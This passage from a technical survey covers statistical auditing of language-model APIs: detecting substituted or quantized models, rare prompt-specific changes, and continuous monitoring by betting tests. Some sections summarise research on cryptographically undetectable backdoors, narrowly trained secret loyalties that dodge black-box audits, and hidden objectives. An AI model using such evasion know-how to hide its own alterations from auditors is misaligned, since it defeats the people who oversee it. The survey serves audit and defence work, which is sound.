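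Before the audit, the tester collects answers from the promised model and from likely substitutes, and trains the classifier on them. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees. It takes 179 measurements of each answer, such as how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs of one symbol are, and estimates the probability that each known model wrote the answer. The answer's score is the negative logarithm of the probability for the promised model, so a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An answer counts as a tell if its score is above a chosen threshold.

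The tester then uses further labelled answers to estimate how often the promised model produces a tell ($\alpha_1$) and how often the substitute does ($q$). Suppose these rates are 5% and 60%, and the tester wants to detect when 30% of requests go to the substitute. Tells would then make up $0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 21.5\%$ of answers instead of 5%. With 40 queries, five or more tells occur 4.8% of the time if every request goes to the promised model and 95% of the time if 30% go to the substitute, so 40 queries are enough.

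The tester repeats this calculation for each prompt, threshold and likely substitute, and picks the prompt that needs the fewest queries to cover all the substitutes. The tester does this before querying the suspect endpoint, so the customer knows the price of the audit in advance and the tester can't keep sampling until something looks suspicious.

The same count gives an estimate of the share. If $\hat f$ is the fraction of answers that are tells, then

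$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\hat f-\alpha_1}{q-\alpha_1}$$

Nine tells in 40 answers give an estimated share of $(0.225-0.05)/(0.60-0.05)$, or about 32%. With so few answers, the standard error is 12 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 15% or 50%. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 900 queries, far more than it takes to detect that something is wrong. If the substitute isn't among the known models, the tester doesn't know $q$, but setting it to 1 gives a lower bound on the share, here 18%.

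### How IRIS performed

Zhang's team tried this on 17 models available through OpenRouter, which make 272 combinations of promised model and substitute. They mixed stored answers in known proportions and used 80 per audit. They left out 54 combinations in which the two tell rates were less than 15 percentage points apart. Some of these were close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models, and in others the promised model's answers weren't distinctive enough. On the remaining 218, the average power was:

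| Share going to the substitute | Power with 80 queries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

When 30% of requests went to the substitute, the power reached 95% for 64% of these combinations, or about half of all 272. It hardly mattered whether the classifier had seen the substitute before. When it hadn't, the average power at 30% was still 78%.

The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it was above 5% for 7.8% of the combinations and reached 56% for one. The worst rates occurred when the latest sample of honest answers happened to contain no tells, so the test treated even a few tells as strong evidence. A more cautious test reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65%, but it also reduced the power to 78%, and one combination still had a false-alarm rate of 39%.

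The calculated budgets were less reliable. In a separate trial, the team set a target of 90% power at a share of 30% and used the procedure to calculate the number of queries, which averaged 112. The actual power averaged 73%, and only 17.8% of the combinations reached the target. The team attributes this to small calibration samples of about 33 answers per combination. With 33 answers, a tell rate of 60% has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, which makes the calculated budget uncertain too.

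Planning the number of queries works better when the substitute handles every request. The tester can run a small pilot, measure how fast the ranking error (one minus the ROC AUC) falls over the first four queries, and extrapolate. If the error is 0.2 after one query and halves with each further query, six queries bring it below 0.01. In a test on 30 pairs of Qwen3 models, harder pairs got more queries, based on pilot results. With an average of about nine queries per pair, 87% of pairs reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number.

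The team also considered a provider that sends some requests to a 4-bit version of the promised model. On the prompt for sixteen zeros and ones, the 4-bit version produced tells 35% of the time for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and every time for one with 4 billion. They calculate that if 10% of requests go to the 4-bit version, detecting it takes about 86 queries for the small model and 30 for the larger one. These figures limit the risk of missing the change, but not the risk of a false alarm. If the 16-bit model produces tells 5% of the time, a test that raises an alarm at the first tell would nearly always raise a false one within 86 queries. Keeping both error rates at 5% would take about 720 queries for the small model and 100 for the larger one.

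### Live endpoints

In four live trials of IRIS, the researchers sent 30% of requests to a substitute model. IRIS detected the substitution in all four, but needed more than 80 queries to do so reliably in one of them. In the three trials with a known substitute, it estimated the share of substituted requests at 26%, 30% and 43%.

The audit of real providers, which flagged 14 of 15 pairs, tested a simpler case. It compared whole endpoints that offered the same open-weight model, using 80 answers per prompt from each, and didn't check for partial substitution. DeepInfra's 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model was easy to tell from another provider's 8-bit version (AUC 0.97), but two providers that both advertised 8-bit weights for Mistral Nemo were even easier to tell apart (AUC 1.00). The only pair that IRIS couldn't distinguish served Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats.

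If the reference answers come from a different provider than the one being tested, a difference in software can produce apparent signs of another model on every request. The formula would then estimate that some requests went to another model, even if the provider being tested never used one.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, first published May 2026) identifies models by answers that depend less on software and settings. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The useful questions fall between common facts, which every large model gets right, and very obscure ones, which no model answers consistently. One model keeps giving the same answer to these questions, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one.

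The promised model generates the questions. The tester keeps those that the promised model answers consistently at two temperatures and, for most models, that a small contrast model answers differently. This left between 105 and 681 questions for each of 16 models. When the six flagship models were asked again, their answers differed from the stored ones only 1.3% to 4.3% of the time. When every request went to the substitute, the test detected all 155 replacements by a model of the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials where the promised model handled every request.

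Fang's team ran IRIS on the same 16 models and got four false alarms in 16 honest trials, a rate of 25%, compared with the 1.7% that Zhang's team reports. Fang's version assumed that an honest endpoint produces tells exactly 5% of the time, with a threshold estimated from 120 answers, whereas Zhang's team measured the honest rate again before each audit.

Partial substitution is harder for KBF to detect because each request contains up to ten questions. The provider sends the whole request to one model or the other, so the answers within it aren't independent evidence about the share of requests diverted. The test therefore counts each request as one observation, recording whether it produced more or fewer mismatches than the same questions did in an earlier check of the reference, and ignores ties. If the endpoint serves only the reference model, both outcomes are equally likely. Seven or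 more increases among eight requests would then happen by chance 3.5% of the time, which is rare enough to raise an alarm.

A second round sends every request again. Fang and colleagues simulated both versions with stored answers, choosing at random which requests went to the substitute. For four substitutes of roughly the same class as the promised model, the smallest share that the test detected with 95% power was:

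| Promised model | Substitute | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi-K2 | 34% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi-K2 | 35% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2 | 42% | 34% |

For cheaper substitutes, the smallest detectable share was 22% to 50% with one round and 15% to 34% with two. Doubling the number of queries should lower this share by a factor of 1.4 under the square law and by a factor of 2 in the $1/\varepsilon$ case. Here the factor was between 1.2 and 1.6. Both rounds use the same reference check, which probably reduces the gain.

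Grouping several questions into each request saves money but makes a partial substitution much harder to detect. At ten questions per request, a list of 300 takes about 30 requests, and if 10% of requests go to the substitute, only about three reach it. Suppose the promised model contradicts its stored answers 2% of the time and the substitute 40% of the time. If the tester knows the 2% rate and asks one question per request, about 260 requests are enough to detect a 10% share. Fang's team tested single questions and made no errors in ten trials with a substitute and five with the promised model, but they tested only complete substitution.

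They also audited 42 endpoints on 11 platforms that resell access to models. Twelve differed significantly from the reference, and ten of these were listed as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one platform, the supposed Opus contradicted the stored answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the reference. This could happen if the platform sent some requests to a different model, or if it sent all of them to a fairly similar one.

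### Tests that compare whole answers

A test that doesn't look for telltale answers usually follows the square law. The string-kernel score (MMD) adds up squared differences in probability, so when 20% of requests go to a different model, the score is only 4% of what complete substitution would produce. The test then needs about 25 times as many completions to detect the change equally reliably. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit versions, the kernel test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

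The rank-based uniformity test behaves similarly. In the earlier example, 100 prompts gave an average statistic of about 3.5 when every answer came from the substitute. When 30% of answers come from the substitute, the average is about 0.46, which is at the alarm threshold, so the test detects the change in somewhat less than half of audits. At 10%, the average is 0.20, barely above the 0.17 for an honest endpoint.

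The areas under the power curve that Zhu and colleagues report give a rough idea of the shares involved. If the power jumped from 5% to 100% at a single point, these areas would put that point at the following shares:

| Substitute, 100 queries | Average power over all shares | Share at which power would jump |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 44% |
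| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 64% |
| Hidden system prompts | 0.86–0.90 | 11–15% |
| Gemma-2 9B or Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | None |

In reality the power rises gradually, so these shares are roughly at the middle of the rise, and reaching 95% power requires a larger share. Power also depends on the kind of prompt. For 4-bit Gemma, the average power was 0.392 on ordinary conversations, 0.297 on mathematics problems and 0.136 on programming tasks.

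### Requests that go to the substitute in runs

So far we have assumed that the provider chooses a model independently for each request. A real server may instead keep a whole session on one model, or switch models only at busy times. Zhang and colleagues simulated runs of requests to the same model, using 80 queries and sending 30% of requests to a substitute that IRIS detected every time under independent routing. IRIS detected the substitute 97% of the time when the runs were about four requests long, and 77% of the time when they were about 16.

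With runs of 16, the 80 queries amount to only about five independent choices, and the chance that all five go to the promised model is $0.7^5$, or 17%. The estimated share was still right on average, but its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 35% of the time. False alarms don't increase, because an honest endpoint always uses the promised model. Spreading the queries over several sessions and times of day brings them closer to independent.

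### When routing depends on the request

All these counts, including those for runs, also assume that routing doesn't depend on whether a request looks like a test. Detection depends on the share of the tester's own requests that go to the substitute. If that share is zero, the answers have exactly the distribution $P$, and no number of queries can reveal the substitute, even if other customers are getting it. Passing a test whose prompts are recognisable as a test is therefore evidence only about requests of that kind.

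This is the main argument for prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and Fang and colleagues generate new factual questions for each promised model. But ordinary prompts can take more queries. When Zhang's team gave a simple classifier one continuation of Wikipedia text at a time, it identified which of nine providers had produced it 9% to 13% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The kernel test shows that many such answers together can still reveal a difference.

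Hardware attestation avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that outside software can't alter, and the hardware certifies which program and weights are running there. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 GPU serving Llama-3 8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 3% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15% and the first token took 9% longer.

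The customer then has to trust the hardware manufacturer and needs published fingerprints of the genuine weights and software to compare with the certificate. Only the provider can set this up. To guard against partial substitution, the certificate also has to cover every answer, because a certificate for one server doesn't cover requests handled by another.

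## Which changes cannot be found with any practical number of queries?

Some changes to an API affect its answers to only a small fraction of possible prompts. For example, a provider might add a filter that blocks questions about one drug, or a rule that adds an instruction whenever a user mentions a certain company. A tester can detect such a change only by sending one of the affected prompts. A diffuse change, by contrast, shifts the answers slightly on nearly every prompt, so a tester can detect it by sending almost any prompt enough times.

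### Three million prompts for one in a million

Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt drawn from the tester's distribution is one of the affected prompts. To make things as easy as possible for the tester, assume that one answer to an affected prompt always gives the change away and that the test never raises a false alarm. The chance that $n$ independently drawn prompts include no affected one is $(1-p)^n$. In that case all the answers come from the old distributions and the tester misses the change. For 95% power,

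$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a change affects one prompt in a million, a test needs about three million randomly drawn prompts to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Tolerating false alarms doesn't help much. A test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most the chance of drawing an affected prompt. If a fraction $p$ of prompts is affected, a test with 5% false alarms and 95% power therefore still needs at least $2.3/p$ prompts, or 2.3 million in this example.

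The arithmetic is the same as for a rare new answer to a fixed prompt, but here the tester has to send different prompts rather than repeat one. If the tester used three million queries to send 30,000 prompts 100 times each, they would have only a 3% chance of including an affected prompt.

The costs below are for queries with 100 input tokens and 50 output tokens, at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). The last column applies if users' prompts follow the same distribution as the tester's.

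| Share of prompts affected | Different prompts needed | API cost | Affected requests per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $0.27 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $27 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $2,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $2.7 million | 1 |

A large customer could afford to send three million queries once, but almost certainly not every hour. Users as a group send far more prompts than any tester. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates that language models receive billions of queries a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make the general point that events too rare to appear in testing will still occur at a noticeable rate after release.

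Real searches are harder than this calculation assumes. If an affected prompt reveals the change only one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many queries. The tester also needs the old model's answers to all three million prompts, either saved before the change or generated from a reference copy. Serving noise is less of a problem. If it makes one unaffected prompt in a thousand look different, the tester gets 3,000 false leads, but repeating those prompts takes few queries compared with the search itself.

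By the same formula, a tester who sees no difference on $n$ different prompts can be 95% confident that the change affects less than about $3/n$ of such prompts. With 100 prompts, as in the rank-based uniformity test, that bound is 3% at best. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that random samples can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the tester will almost certainly see no occurrences in either case.

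### Choosing prompts as one goes

Choosing prompts based on earlier answers doesn't help if the tester has no idea which prompts the change affects and the model behaves as before on all others. Until the tester sends an affected prompt, every answer has the same distribution as it would without the change, so it contains no information about which prompts are affected. A list of prompts written in advance would therefore be just as good for finding the first affected prompt.

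If every possible prompt is equally likely to be affected, with probability $p$, then a list of $n$ prompts contains an affected one with probability at most $np$. A tester therefore needs at least $0.95/p$ prompts for a 95% chance of including an affected one, however they choose the prompts. That many is enough if only one prompt is affected and the tester never repeats a prompt. If many prompts are affected and scattered at random, the tester needs about $3/p$.

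Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove a similar result for fairness audits and call it "No need to aim". Their auditor measures how much more often a yes-or-no model approves one group than another. After the audit, the company may switch to a different model, provided that it gives the same answers to the inputs the auditor checked. If the company's models can produce any pattern of answers, the range of values that the approval gap can still take is

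$$2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor checked. The formula doesn't depend on which members of each group the auditor picked, so no clever choice beats random sampling. Checking 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, compared with 2 before the audit.

The theorem applies only to very flexible models. In experiments where the auditor checked 10% of the data, linear models left the company little room on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models left nearly the full range on two of the three datasets. Language models are far more flexible than any model in these experiments, so a tester can't count on a few answers to determine the rest.

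A tester who knows roughly where to look needs far fewer queries. Suppose a change affects 1% of the prompts on some topic, and one ordinary prompt in 10,000 is on that topic. The change affects one prompt in a million overall, but a tester who suspects the topic needs only about 300 prompts on it. Knowing the form of the rule can help even more. If a filter acts on all prompts above some length, and the cutoff is somewhere below 1,000 words, the tester can detect it with one 1,000-word prompt. The tester can then find the cutoff with about ten more prompts, because each can halve the remaining range.

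It also helps to know which input is suspicious. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker must change a yes-or-no function's answer at one randomly chosen input, while changing its answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender gets either the changed function with that input or the original function with a random one, and has to decide which. The defender can predict the original answer from $m$ other inputs and their answers, and suspect a change if the actual answer differs.

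The prediction can fail because $m$ is too small, with probability up to about $d/m$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the possible functions can show every pattern of answers. It can also fail because the $m$ inputs include a changed one, with probability up to about $m\varepsilon$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, 30,000 inputs keep both risks near 3%. If the functions are so flexible that $d$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, no choice of $m$ works, and Christiano and colleagues prove that other strategies can't do much better. Instead of predicting, a user with a reference copy can run the prompts that matter on both models and compare the answers, which checks only those prompts.

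### Alterations that no efficient tester can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for every training procedure there is a way to produce altered models that no efficient tester with query access can tell from clean ones. Even if such a tester can query both the original and the altered model, it can't find an input on which they differ, though someone with a secret key can do so easily.

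The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't feasibly invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem holds if any such function exists, so a break in one encryption scheme wouldn't refute it.

"Efficient" means that the tester's running time, and therefore the number of queries, grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter $n$. The person who alters the model chooses $n$, and a larger value makes the alteration harder to detect. If $A$ is the tester's algorithm, $h$ the clean model and $\tilde h$ the altered one, the theorem says that

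$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}\text{ reports a change}] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h}\text{ reports a change}]\right|$$

is negligible, which means that it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$. The tester's power is then practically equal to the false-alarm rate. If the difference were $n^3/2^n$, for example, it would be about $6 \times 10^{-33}$ at $n = 128$. The theorem itself describes only how the difference shrinks as $n$ grows and gives no such figure for any particular model.

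This obstacle is stronger than the $3/p$ bound, which assumes that the tester has no information about which prompts are affected. Here the tester may know everything about how the alteration works except the key. A tester with unlimited time could still try every possible input.

The theorem establishes that such alterations exist, not that ordinary updates are among them. An alteration covered by the theorem must leave the answers to prompts that anyone can send unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, quantization and new system prompts usually change them. The proof also covers only models that return a fixed label or number for each input, not models that generate text randomly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that inspecting the weights might reveal the alteration, which this theorem does not rule out. They prove a separate result for testers with full access to the weights, but only for certain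 simple training methods.

The affected inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, so users would almost never come across one by accident, and the risk comes from people who have the key.

### Why ordinary updates are easier to detect

Most language models use the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on a conversation about cooking also shifts the logits that follow an unrelated prompt. This is why Chauvin and colleagues could detect fine-tuning with the prompt "x". If a change affects nearly every prompt, $p$ is close to 1 and an affected prompt is easy to find. The number of queries needed then depends on the size of the shift and what the API returns.

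The theory of border inputs gives part of the reason, since almost every direction of change in the weights moves two tied logits apart. But this doesn't guarantee a shift large enough to detect. From the proof by Chauvin and colleagues, one can work out the typical shift in the gap between the two logits when the weights move a distance of 1 in a random direction. The last layer alone contributes

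$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\lVert r\rVert^2+1)}{q}}$$

where $q$ is the number of weights and $r$ is the list of values that the last layer receives. With 8 billion weights and $\lVert r\rVert = 100$, this is only 0.0016, although the earlier layers add to it.

The experiments support the practical argument in the cases of full fine-tuning, pruning and random noise. But pruning and noise alter weights throughout the model by design. Only fine-tuning tests whether a change aimed at some prompts spreads to others, and the training examples in TinyChange were varied conversations rather than examples of one narrow behaviour. Gao and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they used prompts from Wikipedia to detect fine-tuning on code. The models in TinyChange also use all their weights for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only some parts of the network. An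 update to one of those parts could affect some prompts much less than others.

LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect in TinyChange, partly because its updates were so small. Their effects may also be more concentrated on certain prompts. Each update has rank 8, so it responds to only eight directions among the thousands in a layer's input. A random vector in a 4,096-dimensional space has only about 4% of its length in those eight directions. Real inputs aren't random, and those that resemble the training examples probably have more. The published experiments don't show how much the updates' small size and this concentration each contribute to the difficulty.

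The argument fails for a filter or rule outside the model that acts only on some prompts. If the rule doesn't apply to "x", the answers to "x" have the same distribution as before, so hourly checks with that prompt could run for years without detecting the change. Other changes outside the weights can affect a wide range of prompts. The model reads the system prompt before every request, so a change to it like the one xAI reported for Grok can also shift the answers to unrelated prompts.

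### Noticing a change and finding out what it is

A test with an unrelated prompt can show that something has changed, but not what. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a cheap alarm that prompts a closer investigation. The alarm doesn't shorten that investigation, because a tester without further clues still needs about three million prompts to find a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million.

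A narrowly trained model can differ measurably from the original even when audits miss the trained behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits missed such a behaviour when the auditors did not know in advance whom it favoured. On ordinary conversations, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the three main models and their originals was between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats.

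When two models differ slightly across many tokens, the number of tokens a likelihood-ratio test needs for 5% false alarms and 95% power is about 5.4 divided by the divergence per token. Here that is roughly 1,300 to 2,800 tokens, or a few pages of text, if the tester can compute both models' probabilities. Someone with both models could therefore detect the training from ordinary answers without learning anything about the behaviour it produced.

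Even this would be difficult for an outside tester. The log-probabilities from vLLM and SGLang differed by about 0.05 per token for identical weights, which corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.001. The narrow training leaves a trace only about 1.5 to 3.5 times as large, so a test that tolerates ordinary differences between hosts could easily miss it. Comparing an endpoint with its own past outputs avoids some of this noise. But if the narrow behaviour arrives with a routine update, the tester can't distinguish the resulting alarm from one caused by the update alone.

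Access to the model's internals can help where more queries don't. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out audits with varying amounts of access, queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a classifier's bias between two groups, but access to the hidden layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another. They also cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a language model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

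## How many queries does continuous monitoring take?

A provider can change a model at any time, so a user who depends on it has to keep testing, and more tests produce more false alarms. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. The same test on 189 endpoints, the number that Chauvin and colleagues monitored through log-probabilities, would raise about 83,000.

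To reduce false alarms to one a year, the tester has to lower each hourly test's false-alarm rate to 1 in 8,760. In the normal approximation, a test with 95% power then needs the expected totals with and without a change to be 5.33 standard deviations apart instead of 3.29. The number of queries grows with the square of this distance, so each test takes $(5.33/3.29)^2$, or about 2.6, times as many. Detecting a change that moves the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 60% therefore takes about 700 queries an hour, or six million a year, instead of 270 an hour.

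Keeping the 5% rate and waiting for three alarms in a row takes fewer queries than lowering the rate, because each test still needs only 270. If the hourly tests are independent, an unchanged endpoint produces three alarms in a row only about once a year. When the model does change, a test with 95% power takes 3.3 hours on average to produce them. The calculation fails if all the tests share one small set of saved reference answers. If that set happens to be unusual, it skews every test in the same direction, and false alarms come in runs.

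### Betting that something has changed

Instead of starting a new sample every hour, the tester could keep adding answers to one sample and repeat the test after each batch. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. With a normally distributed score and ten equal batches, testing at the 5% level after each batch gives an overall false-alarm rate of about 19%. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

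Testing by betting avoids this problem. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each answer. The tester can use any rule for the factor, as long as the rule is fixed before the answer is seen and the factor averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5%.

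Suppose the tester stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. If the model hasn't changed, no bet is favourable, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be more than 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It holds for a run of any length, so the tester can check the result after every answer and stop at any time.

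If the tester knows the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$, the best factor is the likelihood ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$. Once the model has changed, the logarithm of the wealth rises with each answer by an average of

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it usually changes if $P$ and $Q$ trade places. The wealth has to grow from 1 to $1/\alpha$, so the expected number of queries is about

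$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

For a shift from 50% to 51%, the divergence is 0.0002 and the betting test takes about 15,000 queries on average. A test with a fixed number of queries needs 27,000 for 95% power. An unlucky run of the betting test can take much longer than average, but it eventually detects the change. On an unchanged endpoint, at least 95% of runs never end, so the test never confirms that nothing has changed. The formula doesn't apply if the new model gives an answer that the old model never gave, because the divergence is then infinite. The test ends when that answer first appears, which takes 100 queries on average if the new model gives it 1% of the time.

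### A large change and a small one

A real tester doesn't know how large the change will be. Suppose the old model answers "yes" half the time and the tester bets on a rise to 60%. Each "yes" then multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each "no" by 0.8. The same bets give very different results depending on the new share of "yes" answers:

| New share of "yes" | Average change in log wealth per answer | Queries until the alarm, on average |
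|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.142 | 22 |
| 70% | +0.061 | 50 |
| 60% | +0.020 | 150 |
| 56% | +0.004 | 790 |
| 52% | −0.012 | Alarm in only 16% of runs |

The test stops sooner when the change is larger, and the tester doesn't have to choose the number of queries in advance. But if the true share is below about 55%, the wealth tends to shrink even though the model has changed, because the tester is betting on too large a shift. Testers can instead split the starting wealth among several bets or adjust the bets as answers come in. The false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as they set each bet before seeing the answer it applies to.

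### Delay against false alarms

A single betting test that runs all year has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in that year. But its bets lose money until the model changes, which delays detection. In the example, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.020 per answer while the model is unchanged, so after 1,000 answers the wealth is down to about a billionth of its starting value. If the share of "yes" then rises to 60%, the test needs about 1,160 more queries, instead of the 150 it would have needed had the change come at the start.

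Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change at an unknown time. In the CUSUM procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, the tester resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so earlier losses no longer matter. The resets remove the limit on the chance of a false alarm, and any such monitor will eventually raise one. The tester instead controls the average time until a false alarm and tries to keep the delay after a real change short. A higher threshold makes both longer.

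*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins at every answer. The monitor raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches a threshold $c$. Without a change, no bettor gains on average, so the expected total after $t$ answers is at most $t$, and the average number of answers before a false alarm is therefore at least $c$. After a change, a bettor who joins at the change needs about $\ln(c)/D(Q\,\|\,P)$ answers to reach $c$ alone.

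This gives a rough price for continuous monitoring. A tester who sends $r$ queries an hour and accepts one false alarm a year sets $c = 8{,}760\,r$. The average delay $T$, in hours, is then

$$T \approx \frac{\ln(8{,}760\,r)}{r\,D(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

For a shift from 50% to 60% that the tester has anticipated, the numbers are:

| Queries per hour | Queries per year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,760 | 19 days |
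| 10 | 87,600 | 2.4 days |
| 100 | 876,000 | 7 hours |
| 700 | 6.1 million | 1 hour |

At 700 queries an hour, the monitor detects a change about as fast as the separate hourly tests. A user who can wait two or three days needs only ten queries an hour, because the monitor accumulates evidence from one hour to the next. Small changes take much longer to detect at that rate, about eight months for a shift from 50% to 51%.

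Zhou's team also deals with changes of an unknown kind. Their monitor continually updates its estimate of how the data have changed, and compares each new observation with a calibration set from before the change. The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, and only if the monitor does not use that set to design its bets. In their experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough. On three real datasets, including one from a clinical note-taking system, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

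These monitors watch a system's ordinary inputs and outputs, so an alarm may mean that the users have changed rather than the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifting prompts, new groups of users, changing document collections and model updates as things a monitor may detect. An API tester can rule out the first two by always sending prompts from the same fixed set.

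### Monitoring one behaviour

Some users care less about whether anything has changed than about whether a model has become more toxic or worse at translation. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for this purpose, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. Each prompt goes to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the scores from all earlier batches, then sets the bet. If the original model's answer scores $b$ and the current model's answer scores $b'$, the wealth is multiplied by

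$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The network's outputs stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't become negative. If the scores have the same distribution for both models, the two $\phi$ terms cancel on average.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much change the test allows. Richter's team measures the distance between two models as the largest average gap $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any network of the chosen kind can produce. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the factor averages at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1, so the test is tolerant. It avoids the huge sample sizes that tolerance requires for whole completions because it compares only one score per answer, but it can't detect a change that doesn't affect the scores.

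For the toxicity experiments, the team fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs, and more heavily altered versions took fewer prompts. Each prompt goes to both models, so 2,000 prompts take 4,000 queries if both are behind APIs. When the team compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

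They then set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only Llama's sampling settings (such as raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2). In every run, the test still detected all five versions fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity, using up to 4,000 prompts. The test detected versions less often as the team raised the tolerance towards each version's actual distance from the original.

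In the translation experiments, the tolerance was the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 8B with the multilingual model Aya-23-8B raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.17 to 0.30. The test detected this switch in nearly all runs with 100 prompts. With larger versions of the two models, the test did not detect the switch in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Adding examples had improved the larger Llama's score almost as much as switching to Aya did, so the tolerance was wide enough to cover the switch.

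Richter's team also tried repeating an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts. It raised four false alarms in 72 runs on unchanged models, compared with one for the betting test. Four is far fewer than one would expect when the test is repeated up to 160 times, probably because both sides answered the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes.

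### Choosing what to ask next

Methods that save queries by choosing them well predate today's language model APIs. In *How Did the Model Change?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2022) studied commercial APIs that classify inputs such as images and text. They described a change by comparing confusion matrices, which show how often inputs of each true class receive each label. Their method, MASA, divides labelled inputs into groups and uses the answers so far to decide which group to sample next, which gives a more accurate estimate of the change from a limited number of queries. They found significant changes between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 cases.

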